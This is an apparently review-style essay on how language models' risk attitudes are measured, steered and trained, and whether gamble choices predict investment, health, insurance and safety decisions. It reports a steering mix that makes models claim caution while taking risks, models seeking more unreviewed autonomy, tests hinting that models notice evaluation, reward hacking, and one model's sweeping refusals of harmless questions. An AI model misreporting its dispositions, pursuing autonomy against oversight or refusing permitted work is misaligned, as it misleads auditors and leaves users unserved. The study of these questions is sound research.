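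Task instructions were the only source that changed both behaviour and self-report. Their effect passed the threshold in 11 of 16 combinations for behaviour and 24 of 32 for self-report. A shared disposition would produce this pattern, so the researchers checked whether the effect came from the wording.

### What the instructions were doing

Telling a model to flip as many cards as possible encourages large numbers as well as risk-taking, so a steering direction built from that instruction could push the model towards large numbers in general. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve more directions for surface features, including quantities, task wording, response format and a tendency to endorse questionnaire items. They then removed from each steering direction whatever it shared with those twelve.

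Task instructions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (interval 18% to 47%), and most of the loss came from removing quantities. The remaining effect did not pass the threshold at any dose from 0.5 to 8. The instructions kept more of their effect on self-report, about two thirds.

The 32% is hard to read as a measure of real risk-taking. In the card task, taking more risk means turning over more cards, so removing quantities may also remove part of the intended policy, as the researchers acknowledge. They also point out that any surface cue they missed would make the remaining effect look larger than it is. These two errors work in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown.

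There is still some transfer. Directions built from statements about a card game made models describe themselves as more willing to take risks in general, even after the researchers removed the surface cues. Most of this effect came from statements of intention, which worked in all four models but are written in the first person and so already resemble a self-description. Plain commands had smaller and less consistent effects, and in OLMo one of them lowered the DOSPERT score.

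### Nearly perpendicular directions

The researchers also measured the cosine of the angle between directions, which is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Ignoring sign, the cosine was on average 0.41 higher between directions that moved the same output than between directions that moved different outputs. Directions for behaviour and for self-report were nearly perpendicular.

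If two directions are nearly perpendicular, that alone is weak evidence that they represent separate traits. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and quite different directions can have the same effect. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2024 search that found more than 800 mutually perpendicular directions that all made a model write code, but this doesn't show that the model has 800 separate coding abilities.

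The removal test is more informative. If the behaviour directions worked through a component shared with the self-report directions, deleting that component should weaken their effect. After the deletion, the task instructions kept 97% of their behavioural effect and the own-choice directions kept 92%.

Self-report looks more unified. When the researchers removed everything that the descriptions of risk-takers shared with the other self-report directions, only 7% of the descriptions' effect remained, compared with 33% for the Big Five descriptions. Describing a thrill-seeker and describing an outgoing, careless person therefore seem to change a model's answers through much the same components. This resembles the general factor in the Basel–Berlin data, which also came mainly from questionnaires. In the models, though, the overlap could reflect a general way of playing a character, with no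 special connection to risk.

A separate version of the test deleted the shared components from the model's activations at every layer as it answered. The directions lost much more of their effect on behaviour in this version, and the own-choice directions kept only 40% of theirs. Directions that start out different may therefore rely on some of the same later computation. But deleting the surface features from the activations also changed the models' answers without steering, so part of the loss may come from damage to the model's ability to give a number at all.

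### Reporting caution while taking risks

Kocielnik and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of direction. They took a direction B that moved behaviour and a direction S that moved self-report, and steered with

(1 − w) × B + w × S,

rescaled to length one, with w between 0.3 and 0.7. To make a model bolder in what it did but more cautious in what it said, they reversed the sign of S.

When the two parts pointed the same way, behaviour and self-report both moved as intended in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed S, behaviour and self-report moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases (69% to 89% depending on the model), compared with 8.5% when the parts were aligned. These figures count only the direction of each change, not its size, so two outputs that moved at random would disagree about half the time.

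The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers picked B and S for having a strong effect on their own outputs and little on each other's, so a mixture should move the two outputs separately. But the result also shows that nothing in the models reliably pulled the outputs back together. Ministral had the largest drop, with a success rate 29 percentage points lower than when the directions were aligned, while Qwen had no drop. B caused part of the difficulty, because the more it raised self-reported risk-taking, the harder it was to move the two outputs in opposite directions.

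Someone with access to a model's activations could add a direction that makes it report caution while it takes more risk, which should worry auditors who rely on questionnaires. This doesn't imply that models misreport their risk-taking in normal use, when nobody adds such a direction.

### How far steering stands in for a disposition

Steering may have been too weak to turn a changed self-description into changed behaviour. To check this, the researchers put the same text into the prompt instead. At the standard dose, prompting had a median effect 11 times as large as steering with the matching direction.

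The methods ranked in a similar order under steering and prompting (rank correlation 0.62), although the correlations within single models were not statistically significant. Descriptions of people still mostly changed self-report. The median share of their total effect on behaviour was 15%, compared with 51% for task instructions. When the descriptions were in the prompt, they did move behaviour in the intended direction, but much less than self-report. There may therefore be a weak link between self-report and behaviour that steering at the standard dose would have missed.

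The prompt test also addresses an objection. The researchers extracted the directions for task instructions at the point where the model gives its answer in the game, but extracted most of those for descriptions of people from neutral text. This alone might have given the task instructions an advantage in the games. Prompting doesn't require choosing where to extract a direction, and the difference between the two kinds of text remained when the researchers used prompts.

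The measurements also have weaknesses. In the balloon task, the models put only about 4% of their probability on a bare number, so the results describe a small part of their likely responses. DOSPERT has no reverse-worded items, so a direction that raises all of a model's ratings will look like one that increases its taste for risk. Scaling by random directions also failed for DOSPERT, making the four models' results less comparable, and the researchers describe the pooled DOSPERT effects as the weakest in the study.

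Steering may also be a poor imitation of a natural disposition. It adds the same vector at every token, whatever the question, while a cautious model might become cautious only once it notices a possible loss. An attitude might also take several directions to represent, or a different kind of computation. The failure of nine methods to find a shared disposition doesn't prove that there isn't one. All four models are small, and they answered in a single step. A larger model that reasons first could write "I am a cautious assistant" and then act on it, so the text would link its self-description to its choice.

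### Steering with a model's own gambles

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, report more transfer than Kocielnik and colleagues found. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and first had it choose between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. After each choice, they kept the gamble the model had picked and replaced the other with a random one. They inferred the model's preferences from how often each gamble appeared over 3,000 rounds.

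They then asked the model how appealing each gamble was, recorded its activations, and used a regression to find which activations were associated with the gambles it preferred. The regression coefficients formed the steering vector. They built a second vector from the model's certainty equivalents and a third by contrasting words such as "danger" with words such as "safety".

The two vectors built from gambles made the model choose the risky option more often when added and less often when subtracted. The vector built from words had little effect on its choices, much like the descriptions in the other study.

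The researchers then asked the model to rate the riskiness of 150 real-life acts from 1 to 7, including bungee jumping, heavy drinking, betting on horses and passing off someone else's work as one's own. Vectors derived only from small gambles changed these ratings as well. When the model completed sentences about the same acts, steering towards risk made phrases such as "a minor offense" more common.

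Zhu and colleagues' result is the best evidence here that a change made with gambles can carry over to other domains. But it concerns how risky something seems, whereas an attitude to risk is how a chooser responds to perceived risk. Sun and colleagues collected both decisions and danger ratings to separate the two, but Zhu and colleagues didn't ask the model to choose between real-life acts.

It is also unclear whether the same vector changed both choices and ratings. Each layer has its own vector, and the best layer for the main vector was 39 for choices but 8 for ratings. In the four models that Kocielnik and colleagues studied, directions built by the same method were almost unrelated when they came from layers eight apart. The vectors from the two gamble-based methods should also be similar if both capture the model's attitude to risk, but their correlation was 0.64 at layer 41 and −0.63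 at layer 1.

The model's sentences didn't always change as expected. When the researchers used the certainty-equivalent vector to make the model more cautious, it called riding a motorcycle "absolutely amazing", and when they used it to make the model bolder, it mentioned the dangers. They also compared steering methods only with each other. They didn't test random directions, which would have shown how far ratings shift when any large vector disturbs the model.

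### Training on lotteries

Fine-tuning is closer to how models acquire their habits. Wang and colleagues, who had fitted utility functions to the lottery choices of six small models, also trained those models to follow a utility function the researchers chose. They generated choices between pairs of lotteries from six target functions, three of which were CRRA functions with r values of 1, 0.71 and −5. An r of −5 is extremely risk seeking. Someone with that value would want almost 18 sure tokens to give up a 50% chance of 20.

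Showing the models up to 40 example choices in the prompt didn't help. Training worked, especially direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the target's choice relative to the option the target rejected. On new pairs of lotteries, models trained this way matched the target's choices 85% to 98% of the time. Those choices include random error, so even someone who knew the exact function would match them only 94% to 99.9% of the time.

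The researchers then gave the models a choice among four lotteries instead of two. The match rate fell to between 71% and 94%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. The drop was sometimes large, as when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a target r of −5 went from 98% to 83%. Knowing the exact function would have given 99.6%.

Guessing is an easy baseline to beat, though. If one lottery in a set has both the highest average payoff and little risk, a model that maximises expected value will pick it, and most of the target functions will also rank it first. A stricter test would use only sets of lotteries on which the risk-averse and risk-seeking targets disagree, and would compare the models before and after training.

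DOSPERT differed more from the training data. The version trained to be the most risk seeking scored highest on financial risk-taking and rated risky activities as less dangerous than the other versions did. Differences between the versions were much smaller in the ethical, health, recreational and social domains. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on lotteries mainly changed the models' attitude to financial risk. These results fit a learned rule about money better than a general attitude to risk. But DOSPERT is a self-report, so the study can't show whether the models' choices about health would have changed.

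Training on choices may still change self-report more than steering does. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jan Betley and others, which found that fine-tuning on risky choices could lead models to describe themselves as risk-seeking. In their own experiments, steering with directions derived from a model's choices barely changed its self-description. They suggest that training can strengthen a link between choices and self-description that is weak in the original model. If so, training a model to take or avoid risks could create agreement between the two that the original lacked, and testing the trained model wouldn't reveal whether the original had a single attitude.

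### Training to a chosen number

Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards precise risk attitudes. The original model's β in their portfolio task was about 0.009. The targets were 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how strongly a chooser with the target β would favour one, and adjusted the model until the gap between its scores for "A" and "B" matched that preference.

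Buchanan and Foster then tested both copies on pairs of portfolios not seen in training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by the standard errors they report, both fall just outside. The misses are tiny in practice. Using the earlier conversion (r ≈ 200β), the second copy has an r of 0.91 instead of 0.90.

Training changed the model's choices a lot. In the earlier example of a safer portfolio with a 5% return and a riskier one with a 10% return, the original model picks the riskier portfolio about 47% of the time by the fitted formula, compared with about 67% for the copy trained towards 0.0045 and 99% for the nearly risk-neutral copy. Part of this difference comes from the scale κ, which rose from 0.039 to 0.72 and 1.0 in the trained copies, so they respond far more strongly to the figures. Both copies also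 became nearly indifferent to the order of identical portfolios.

This experiment shows that a developer can train a model to answer one kind of question with a chosen risk attitude. The test portfolios were new but had the same form as those in training, so the experiment can't distinguish a changed attitude from a well-learned formula for portfolios. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether such a preference would persist in other domains or when a model reasons at length.

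Their prompts also state returns as percentages and never say how much money is at stake. The models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested became much more cautious as the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million, so an attitude installed with small sums might not hold for large ones. Zhu and colleagues come close to testing this. They built their vectors from gambles of up to $100 and tried them on choices that included $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000. But their measure of success averages over four gambles, two of which involved $100 or less, so it doesn't show the effect on large sums separately.

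A direct test would be to train a model on small gambles towards a fixed r and then raise the stakes. With an r of 0.5 and no other wealth, the model should value a 50% chance of $20 at $5, and a 50% chance of $10 million at $2.5 million. If it valued the larger gamble at about $5 million, it would have gone back to expected value. If it valued that gamble at much less than $2.5 million, the extra caution that untrained models show at high stakes would have persisted after training.

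## Whether gambles predict insurance, investment, health and safety choices

A bank can test a model on coin-flip gambles in a few minutes, but the results help predict how the model will handle a customer's pension only if it is about equally cautious with both. In the broadest test of this, Mikaelson and colleagues compared models' choices in plain gambles with their choices in thirteen realistic scenarios.

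Six scenarios concern people: a treatment for a neurological disease, a pension fund for teachers, crops for a region in drought, a subway extension, a school curriculum and the restoration of a national park. In the other seven, the model decides about its own processing speed, user ratings, energy supply, training data, tools, autonomy and number of users. Each scenario offers a choice between a sure result and an even chance of a better or a worse one. The researchers vary the sure result to find where the model switches, as they did with tokens.

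### Separating the story from the numbers

If a model is more cautious about the pension fund than about tokens, the reason could be the subject matter or the numbers, because the gap between the good and bad outcomes is much wider in some scenarios than in others.

| Scenario | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Average | Largest possible premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment (extra years of life) | 2 | 15 | 8.5 | 76% |
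| Pension fund (yearly return) | 2% | 12% | 7% | 71% |
| School curriculum (test score) | 58 | 82 | 70 | 17% |
| AI autonomy (unreviewed decisions per 100) | 10 | 80 | 45 | 78% |
| AI training data (accuracy) | 60% | 95% | 77.5% | 23% |

The last column gives the premium, as a percentage of the average, for someone cautious enough to accept the worse outcome for certain rather than gamble. In their first analysis, Mikaelson and colleagues called a model strongly risk averse if its premium was above 20%. No model, however cautious, could meet that standard for the school curriculum.

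To put the scenarios on one scale, they locate the model's certainty equivalent within the range of the gamble:

u = (certainty equivalent − worse outcome) / (better outcome − worse outcome).

When the odds are even, a risk-neutral chooser has a u of 0.5, and lower values mean more caution. A model that gives up the pension gamble for a sure 5% has a u of (5 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 0.3.

A model might still react to the size of the numbers or the gap between them, whatever the story. The researchers measure this reaction in what they call an anchor study. They give each model sixteen dollar gambles with no story at all, combining four average payoffs ($4, $20, $100 and $200) with four spreads. They then fit a formula that predicts the model's u from the average and the spread, and use it to calculate the u the model would have in a bare gamble with the scenario's numbers. Any remaining difference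 is the effect of the scenario:

scenario effect = u in the scenario − u predicted from the numbers.

GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has a predicted u of about 0.48 for every gamble, so if only the numbers mattered, it should switch at a sure pension return of about 6.8%. If it switched at 5.5%, its u would be 0.35 and the scenario effect would be −0.13. The researchers count an effect only if its confidence interval lies more than half a step from zero, where a step is the gap between consecutive sure amounts.

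This correction accounts for the size of the printed number but not for the amount of money it represents. The average pension return is 7%, so the baseline is a gamble with an average payoff of $7, even though one percentage point could be worth millions to a real fund. If a model is more cautious with large sums, the method will attribute that caution to the subject of pensions.

The baseline is doubtful for some models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a u between 0.31 and 0.43 at the four extremes of the anchor grid. In the stakes test, which also used plain dollar gambles, those values would imply a premium of 7% to 19%, but Llama's never exceeded 4%. The stakes test prompt includes the gamble's expected value, which may explain the difference. Qwen3-8B also looked risk neutral in the stakes test, but in the widest anchor gambles it took every sure amount, however small, so the researchers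 could not fit a baseline.

### Stakes, beneficiaries and consequences

In the stakes test, the frontier models' premiums rose with the payoffs. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average. Under CRRA, as the average payoff increases from $10 to $10 million, r rises from 0 to about 0.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from about 0.75 to 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 5. CRRA, however, assumes that r is the same at every scale.

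Unlike Holt and Laury's human subjects, the four frontier models became more cautious even though the payoffs were imaginary. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be copying human behaviour from their training data, or that alignment training makes them more careful as the consequences grow. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

The effect matters because companies usually try out a system on small decisions first. In one hypothetical example, a risk-neutral hedge fund manager tests a model with a small sum and then gives it the whole portfolio. The model would become more cautious than the manager wants, at a cost of millions in expected returns.

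Five of the nine models also chose differently depending on who would receive the tokens. Kimi K3 valued the gamble at 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself and at 7.76 when it chose for a person, the largest gap between beneficiaries in the study. Under CRRA, it would be expected to invest nearly all of the $10 in the investment question for itself but only about $5.90 for a person. The gamble's value also fell from 9.50 to 8.34 for GLM-5.2, from 9.10 to 7.98 for Opus 5, from 10.44 to 9.58 for Llama and from 9.50 to 9.10 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B showed no meaningful difference between beneficiaries.

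As with Opus 5, these gaps may reflect a model's estimate of human caution instead of its own attitude. Kimi K3's choices for a person imply an r of about 0.27, close to the 0.21 implied by the average investment in Charness and Gneezy's experiment, so it may be making a reasonable guess about people. But GPT-5.6 Sol chooses as if the person were almost risk neutral, which most people aren't.

The researchers also told the models that the tokens would have consequences. In some versions, the final number of tokens determined how many extra processor cores the model or another AI system would get, or how strongly developers would steer its later answers towards helpful and aligned behaviour. When the model chose for a person, each token was worth $10. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a statistically reliable shift, 18 of them towards the sure amount. Opus 5's certainty equivalent fell by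 0.51 tokens when its own processor cores were at stake and by 1.06 when steering was. Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't respond to either, but became more cautious by 0.67 tokens when a person's money was at stake. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any of the consequences.

Most of these shifts are small. Apart from Opus 5's response to steering, every reliable shift was less than the one-token step between sure amounts. The shifts also mostly added up when researchers combined changes. Gemini moved by 0.39 tokens when it chose for a person instead of itself and by a further 0.67 when the tokens became money, which matches the 1.06 found when both changes were made. This lets researchers forecast the effect of a combination they haven't tested from changes they have.

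### How much the scenarios changed

GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered all thirteen scenarios except the pension fund much as their choices in bare gambles predicted. The earlier models were less predictable. Over the thirteen scenarios and eight versions of the token gamble, the context shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13 and DeepSeek V3's in 5.

Nine of the thirteen scenarios made Opus 5 more cautious than its baseline, and none made it bolder. Its average shift in u over all 21 cases was −0.094 (interval −0.150 to −0.038). The largest shifts, −0.44 for autonomy and −0.31 for the number of users it serves, came in scenarios about its own position. With a baseline of about 0.43, the shift for user numbers means it would take about 8 million users for certain rather than an even chance of 50 million or 2 million, which averages 26 million.

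For two models, the bare gambles predicted too much caution. GLM-5.2 valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at only about $65 but was close to risk neutral in the token and AI scenarios. Llama was less cautious than its baseline in all 21 cases and close to risk neutral in 20. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude from Llama's written reasoning that it assumes a risk attitude for the decision-maker when the prompt doesn't describe one, and that this assumption changes with the stakes. The assumption is unnecessary when a scenario supplies a person and a purpose.

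The summary scores that the researchers propose for each model leave out much of this. The domain sensitivity score measures how often a usually risk-averse model is risk seeking, or a usually risk-seeking model is risk averse. Opus 5 was never reliably risk seeking, so it scores zero, the same as every other model, even though the subject changed Opus 5's choices in most of the scenarios.

### Investment

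GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were almost risk neutral in the token gamble, with an r of at most 0.13. In the pension scenario, both had a risk premium above 20%, so they would accept a sure return of less than 5.6% instead of the gamble. If they judged the options by the fund's value after ten years, that would imply an r of more than 2. Their near-neutral choices about tokens therefore did not predict how cautious they would be with a pension.

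Their explanations refer to the people who depend on the fund. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a sure 5.5% in one reply because ten years at 2% would endanger teachers' retirement security. Gemini accepted a sure 5% in one reply to avoid a return below inflation. In another it rejected the same 5% because public pension funds typically assume returns of 6.5% to 7.5%, so locking in 5% would guarantee a shortfall.

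The pension scenario also produced less orderly choices. Several models that were consistent elsewhere sometimes became less likely to take the sure option as that option improved. In 82 replies, 74 of them about the pension fund, models calculated something more elaborate than a simple average, as GPT-5.6 did when it averaged final wealth. In 53 of the 82, the model still chose the option with the higher expected value.

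Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the training data contain a lot of specific advice about prudent investing, which a model can apply directly. Larger stakes could also be part of the explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol's 8% premium at $10 million corresponds to about 11% for a gamble with the pension fund's wider spread. This is around half the premium in the pension fund scenario, though a real pension fund could hold much more than $10 million.

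The paper first reports that no scenario moved Claude Sonnet 5 from its baseline, but later reports that the pension fund scenario made it more cautious.

Gambles predicted investment poorly in other models too. Across the 50 models that Ouyang and colleagues tested, the size of a model's bet was only weakly related to its stock fund score.

### Health

In the treatment scenario, the model is a policymaker who recommends one of two drugs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose much as they did in bare gambles. This is weaker evidence than it seems that gambles predict medical choices, because the policymaker isn't really gambling. With the riskier drug, half of the patients live another 15 years on average and half live another 2. If thousands of patients take it, their average will almost certainly be close to 8.5 years. Individual patients face a risk, but the policymaker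 mainly has to decide whether an unequal result is acceptable.

By contrast, the whole pension fund gets 12% or 2%, and all the teachers share the result. One of Opus 5's replies includes a similar point about the pension, that a single bet held for ten years has no chance to average out. A model could therefore be cautious about the pension and neutral about the drug without having different risk attitudes for money and health. Researchers could test this by rewriting the treatment scenario so that the drug works either for everyone or for no one.

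Health decisions outside this scenario are harder to connect to gambles. Wang and colleagues compared successive OpenAI models in a gambling task and argue that their results matter for clinical decision support, but the task involved no clinical decisions. Sun and colleagues tested emergency triage but no plain gambles. Two of their models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, also appear in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, which used gambles. Sonnet 4.5 was the more cautious of the two in both the gambles and triage.

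This agreement is weak evidence, because two unrelated tests would put a pair of models in the same order half the time. Sonnet 4.5 also accepted more of the unfavourable gambles, so some of its apparent caution in gambles may be noise. Testing more models on both the gambles and the triage cases would be much more informative.

### Insurance

Insurance has the least evidence of the four domains. No published study seems to have compared a language model's own insurance choices with its choices in gambles. Existing work on models and insurance mostly tests other abilities. For example, *InsurAgent* (2025) had models play householders and estimate how likely they were to buy flood insurance. It reports that general-purpose models consistently overestimated these probabilities, but this result concerns the models' beliefs about people rather than their own caution.

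In *Loyal Agents* (2026), a model decides whether to buy a renters' policy for a user, but the user's requirements, such as a premium of at most $45 a month and a deductible below $500, determine the right choice. The industry benchmark *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (2025) tests skills such as applying an insurer's rules to a customer with high blood pressure. A model could do well on either test without any particular attitude to risk.

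Mikaelson and colleagues' results can't fill this gap because all their gambles have even odds, while insurance usually covers unlikely losses. A chooser might value every dollar equally and treat a 50% chance as 50%, but treat a 10% chance as 20%. It would be risk neutral in every coin flip, yet it would pay up to $200 to insure against a 10% chance of losing $1,000, twice the expected loss. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (2024) describes excessive insurance against unlikely events as a possible result of this kind of weighting.

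Chen, Domingo and Hayes, in *Evaluating Risk Preferences in GPT Models*, used a question closer to insurance, asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to choose between a sure loss of $10 and a 10% chance of losing $100. The sure loss is in effect the price of full cover, set at the expected loss. Ge and colleagues also included a sure loss and some low probabilities, but their 324 questions per model were all versions of the same three pairs of gambles, so the results can't show how a model's choices change as a loss becomes rarer.

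*Risk-insurance parity* (2025) explains that a risk-averse person may refuse insurance that costs more than the expected loss, and that someone who accepts such a policy for one risk isn't necessarily risk averse in general. Researchers therefore need to offer the same cover at several prices.

Insurance would be a clear test, because insurers normally have to charge more than the expected loss to cover their costs. If GPT-5.6 Sol treated insurance as it treats tokens, it would advise a family against insuring its house. Its caution with the pension fund suggests it might recommend the policy instead.

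Researchers could adapt the design of *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes* (Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor, 2019). The study measured several parts of 1,730 people's risk attitudes, including probability weighting and loss aversion, then used those measurements in seventeen standard models of choice to try to predict demand for insurance.

### Safety

Mikaelson and colleagues come closest to AI safety in their scenarios about the model's own autonomy and resources. In the autonomy scenario, the model chooses between a guaranteed number of decisions without human review and a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10 such decisions in every 100. Opus 5's shift of −0.44 puts its switching point near the bottom of this range, so it would take a guarantee of little more than 10 over a gamble that averages 45.

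It is doubtful whether this is an attitude to risk. In one reply, Opus 5 chose a sure 14 and explained that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake, because human review catches errors it can't detect itself. Someone who sees no benefit in more autonomy has no reason to gamble for it, whatever their attitude to risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol treated autonomy as something to maximise and chose the gamble over a sure 34. The models' choices therefore differ at least partly because they value autonomy differently.

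The difference still matters for safety, because a developer would want to know that a model gambles for more independence whenever the average outcome is higher, even if the model is risk-neutral. But a stated choice between two imaginary governance rules may not predict what a model does when it can avoid real oversight. Mikaelson and colleagues cite evidence that models' stated preferences correlate only weakly with their behaviour as agents, and that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. They leave to future research whether the models' risk profiles predict behaviour such as reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

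Many safety decisions also don't involve even odds. An agent that considers disabling a safeguard might face a large chance of finishing its task faster and a tiny chance of a disaster. Coin flips can't show how a model treats such unlikely outcomes.

### The model that refused to choose

The researchers ran all the tests on Claude Opus 5.5 but left it out of the main analysis because it refused so many questions. It refused every question about tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no consequences, and 69% of those about tokens for a person. In the scenarios, it refused 70% of questions about AI systems and 33% of those about people. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 questions, and Sonnet 5 refused none of its 18,150.

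The paper describes Opus 5.5 as extremely risk averse, but the refusals are poor evidence for that. In the autonomy scenario, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first in the prompt and 1% of the time when the sure option did, and risk aversion shouldn't depend on the order. The model also refused up to 33% of the time on some plain dollar gambles, and neither the average payoff nor the spread explained the pattern. The safety filter that blocked the answers returned no explanation.

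Dropping the refusals can bias the estimate of a model's risk attitude. If a model refuses mostly when the prompt lists the gamble first, most of its remaining answers will come from prompts that list the sure option first, and any effect of order on its choices will distort the estimate. Refusals also matter in practice, because an agent that refuses to choose between two pension funds leaves the money where it is, which may be riskier than either fund.

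### Whether a model should be equally cautious everywhere

Being equally cautious in every domain would make a model easier to predict, but it may not make the model better. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three bets with the same average payoff of 4.5:

- a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1;
- a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001;
- a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of winning about 5.5 million, which otherwise loses 1.

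Someone who is always risk neutral has no preference between these bets, but few people would risk a million for an average gain of 4.5.

The right level of caution also depends on whose decision it is. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two people, Nate and Kate, who agree on how much better one restaurant is than another and on the chance of getting a table there. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the worse restaurant. An AI assistant that treated them alike would displease one of them, even if it judged their tastes and the odds correctly. Among human professionals, lawyers follow standards set by their profession, whereas a personal assistant's duties depend mostly on what the client wants.

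Repetition is another reason for a model to be more cautious in some choices than in others. When a company uses a model for thousands of small, unrelated purchases, the good and bad results can average out, so the company loses little by being risk neutral. A household has only one set of retirement savings, so a model that is neutral about the purchases and cautious about the savings may be serving both customers well.

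Mikaelson and colleagues accept that different attitudes may suit different contexts, but point out that the more a model's caution varies, the less a controlled test will reveal about its behaviour in a new setting. They suggest that users who need predictability should choose models that respond little to the domain, and those who need flexibility should choose more responsive ones. They also worry that the newest models are moving towards two extremes, with some refusing too often and others staying risk neutral in almost every situation.

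A flexible model can still be predictable if its caution follows a known rule. Opus 5's cautious replies often mention harm beyond the stated numbers, legal or ethical duties, and gains that matter less than equal losses. Mikaelson and colleagues don't yet have a rule based on these features. They report that the features alone aren't enough to predict a choice, and that they are very unsure why some models respond to them and others don't. For now, a company that wants Opus 5's flexibility has to test it separately on each kind of decision the model will make, with sums as large as the real ones.
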